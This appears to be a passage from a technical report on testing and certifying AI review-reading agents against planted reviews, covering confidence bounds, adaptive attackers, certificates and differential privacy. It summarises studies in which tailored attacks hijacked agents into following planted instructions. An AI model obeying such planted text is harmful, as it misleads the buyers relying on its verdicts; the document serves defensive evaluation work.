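Suppose a planted review changes the verdict in none of 300 independent trials. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this rule for medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a change.

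The usual formula for a margin of error, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, fails here. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that it gives a margin of zero when a test finds no failures. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If the agent's conclusion changes in none of 300 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%. If it changes in three, the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%.

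Ten runs on each of 30 products don't count as 300 independent trials, because a review that fails once on a product will probably fail again. Results on different questions can also be related. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments, each group of ten questions shared planted passages, so they treated each group as a unit when calculating margins of error. If the questions in each group always gave the same result, 300 questions would give only as much information as 30. Finding no changed conclusions would then show only that the rate of change was below about 10%. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

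More questions usually help more than more runs. If V is the variance between questions, W the average variance between runs of the same question, K the number of runs and n the number of questions, Miller gives

variance of the average = (V + W / K) / n

Extra runs reduce only the W part of the variance, while extra questions reduce both parts. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one run to ten then reduces the variance by 60%, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

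Using the same products in every version also makes the estimate more precise. In the example with rates of 7% and 19%, if the developer tested each version once on a different set of 300 products, the 12-point effect of the planted text would have a margin of error of about 5.3 points. If both versions used the same 300 products and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 3.9 points.

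The developer must also decide which questions the result describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second estimate has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. A flip rate measured on 300 kitchen appliances may apply to the shop's other appliances, but it is not a good estimate for medicines.

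### Attackers who adapt

These calculations cover only the attacks that the developer tested. A rival whose first review fails can write another.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a similar jump for an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack made the agent follow a planted instruction in 11% of tests. Specialists then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of tests.

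Newer models still have this problem. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round, so a developer might find the most useful test attacks by looking for ones that work on a resistant model.

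None of these experiments measured false claims in reviews. The closest evidence is the ranking experiment by Caville and colleagues, in which an automated attacker succeeded far more often with 20 tries than with one.

A low success rate can be much less reassuring when a rival can try repeatedly. If each new draft independently had a 1% chance of working, a rival who tried 300 drafts would have a 95% chance that at least one would work. Real tries aren't independent, though. When NIST repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have had a much lower chance than others.

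The proposed test should therefore give an attacker a fixed number of tries per product, such as 100, and full knowledge of how the agent works. The developer would report the flip rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries. The developer should then test each winning review again in a fresh set of runs, because the best of 100 may have succeeded partly by luck.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Even 100 tries can miss an attack that works. Proofs avoid this problem by covering every text an adversary could write, but they have other costs:

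| | Certificate | Differential privacy | Tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One question and its sources | Every question | Questions like those tested |
| Attacks covered | Any text within the limit | Any text within the limit | Attacks that the testers tried |
| Limit on movement | The result stays above a stated quality | The chance of any result changes by a limited amount | Flips stay below a stated rate |
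| Main drawback | No protection for close votes | Random errors even without an attack | A better attack may exist |

A certificate for a majority vote protects a verdict either completely or not at all. RobustRAG's certificates covered about 70% of multiple-choice questions and far fewer questions with written answers.

Differential privacy gives every question the same partial protection. Its purpose is to protect people's data, but its definition also limits how much one record can influence a result. A randomised method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of documents D and D′ that differ by one document and any set S of possible results,

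P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

*Private-RAG* (2025) compares two sets of documents that are identical except that one has an extra document, which fits the case of a planted item. Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is 0, and the agent advises against the blender in 2% of runs without the planted review. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, the planted review can raise that rate to at most 3.3%, whatever the rival writes.

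The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. With δ at 0, the limits are:

| ε | A 2% chance can rise to | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 24 points |
| 1 | 5.4% | 46 points |
| 2 | 14.8% | 76 points |
| 10 | 99.996% | 99.99 points |

The last column is (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), in percentage points. Even at ε = 0.5, a planted review could raise the chance of a bad verdict from about 38% to 62%. Two planted reviews double ε, so a 2% chance could rise to at most 5.4%, compared with 3.3% for one review.

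### From the median to a private vote

Robust statistics limits the effect of bad values, and differential privacy limits the effect of any value, so methods from one field often help in the other. *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2012) credits Dwork and Lei (2009) with first linking the two. Dwork and Lei built private versions of robust estimates such as the median and the trimmed mean. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) proves that sufficiently strong differential privacy makes a method robust. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) argues for the converse.

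An ordinary median isn't differentially private, because one extra value can move it across a gap and change the result every time. A private version adds randomness, so that one value changes the probability of each result only by a limited amount.

For votes, one standard method picks each verdict with a probability proportional to e^(ε × votes / 2). With ε = 0.5, it gives these results:

| Honest votes, buy–don't buy | Chance of "don't buy" | With one planted vote against |
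|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| 7–1 | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| 70–10 | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% |

An ordinary majority vote would recommend the 7–1 blender every time, with or without the planted review. The private vote advises against it nearly one time in five, even without the planted review. With 80 honest votes split 70–10, these random errors almost disappear, but a single planted vote couldn't have changed an ordinary majority vote either. A certificate is better for a question like this. The private vote helps most when the honest votes are close, but its verdict is then almost random. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) recommends its method for questions covered by enough documents that no one person's documents affect the response.

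The table assumes that the planted review adds a vote without displacing another. If it replaces an honest review, the list loses one item and gains another, which doubles ε. In a web search, a planted page might also change which other pages the agent retrieves. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes making the retrieval step differentially private too, so a guarantee can cover the whole process.

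### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much such a guarantee reduces the quality of written answers. In their system, a model answers the question separately from each of 80 documents, and software counts how many answers contain each word. The software releases the most common words only if a randomised test finds a large enough gap between their counts and those of the other words. The model then writes its final answer using the released words, much as in RobustRAG's keyword method. If the test fails, the model answers from memory.

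On 100 Google queries, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.67 without documents, on a 100-point measure of how closely its words matched the reference answers. With the private system, it scored 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the system generally did no better than the model without documents, and sometimes did worse.

The documents therefore began to help only at levels where the limit on influence is weak. At ε = 2, a 2% chance can rise to 14.8%, and at ε = 8, to 99.97%. The main tests used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models made better use of the released words, so the limit may take away less of the documents' benefit for current models.

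Other systems use even weaker settings. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed five systems and found values of ε from 1 to 40, with three tested mainly near 10. At ε = 10, the chance of a result can grow by a factor of about 22,000. The systems may resist planted documents much better than that in practice, but the evidence for this would come from testing, not from the guarantee.

Zhang describes two further problems for privacy that are less serious for influence. Each answer can reveal a little more about a document, so the total ε grows with the number of answers. But a buyer who asks about a blender once gets one answer, so the single-answer limit applies. Showing the retrieved documents also breaks a privacy guarantee, because it reveals their text. An agent that only needs to limit influence could apply the limit to its verdict and list its sources separately, though the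 planted review might then persuade the buyer directly.

### A template for the promise

A guarantee is hard to check unless it includes its conditions. The template below is also a proposal, filled in for an imaginary shop. The shop's agent reads every review of a product separately, records one vote per verified buyer and follows the majority. The guarantee covers a product only if the leading verdict is at least two votes ahead.

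| Part of the promise | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Questions covered | Whether to buy a kitchen appliance that the shop sells |
| Minimum of independent honest items | Nine reviews by separate buyers, each giving a vote for or against |
| Adversary's limit | One buyer's account and one review with any text, but no access to the shop's software |
| Permitted movement | No change in the verdict, and a change of at most 10 percentage points in the share of votes in favour |
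| Share of questions covered | 410 of 500 appliances (82%) |

The shop can check this promise from the winning margin, without knowing which review is planted. It counts only products with at least ten votes, so at least nine are honest. The shop should store each review's vote, because a model that reread the reviews might vote differently.

A rival can still stop the guarantee from covering a product. If honest buyers vote 6–4 in favour, one planted vote makes it 6–5, and the lead is then too small for the guarantee to apply. The agent should report the count and tell the buyer that one review could have decided the verdict. But the rival can't make the agent give a changed verdict and mark it as covered by the guarantee.

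The 82% describes the shop's current products. If the 500 appliances were a random sample from a larger catalogue, the share would have a margin of error of about three points. The share would be lower if the promise had to withstand a rival with two accounts, because the leading verdict would need to be three votes ahead. The shop could publish the share for one, two and three accounts, so readers could choose the limit they find realistic.

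An agent whose model reads all the reviews together would need a different entry for permitted movement, such as "a flip rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, against attackers with 100 tries per product". A web-searching agent would struggle to fill in the minimum number of independent honest items, because it usually can't tell whether ten pages have ten different authors.
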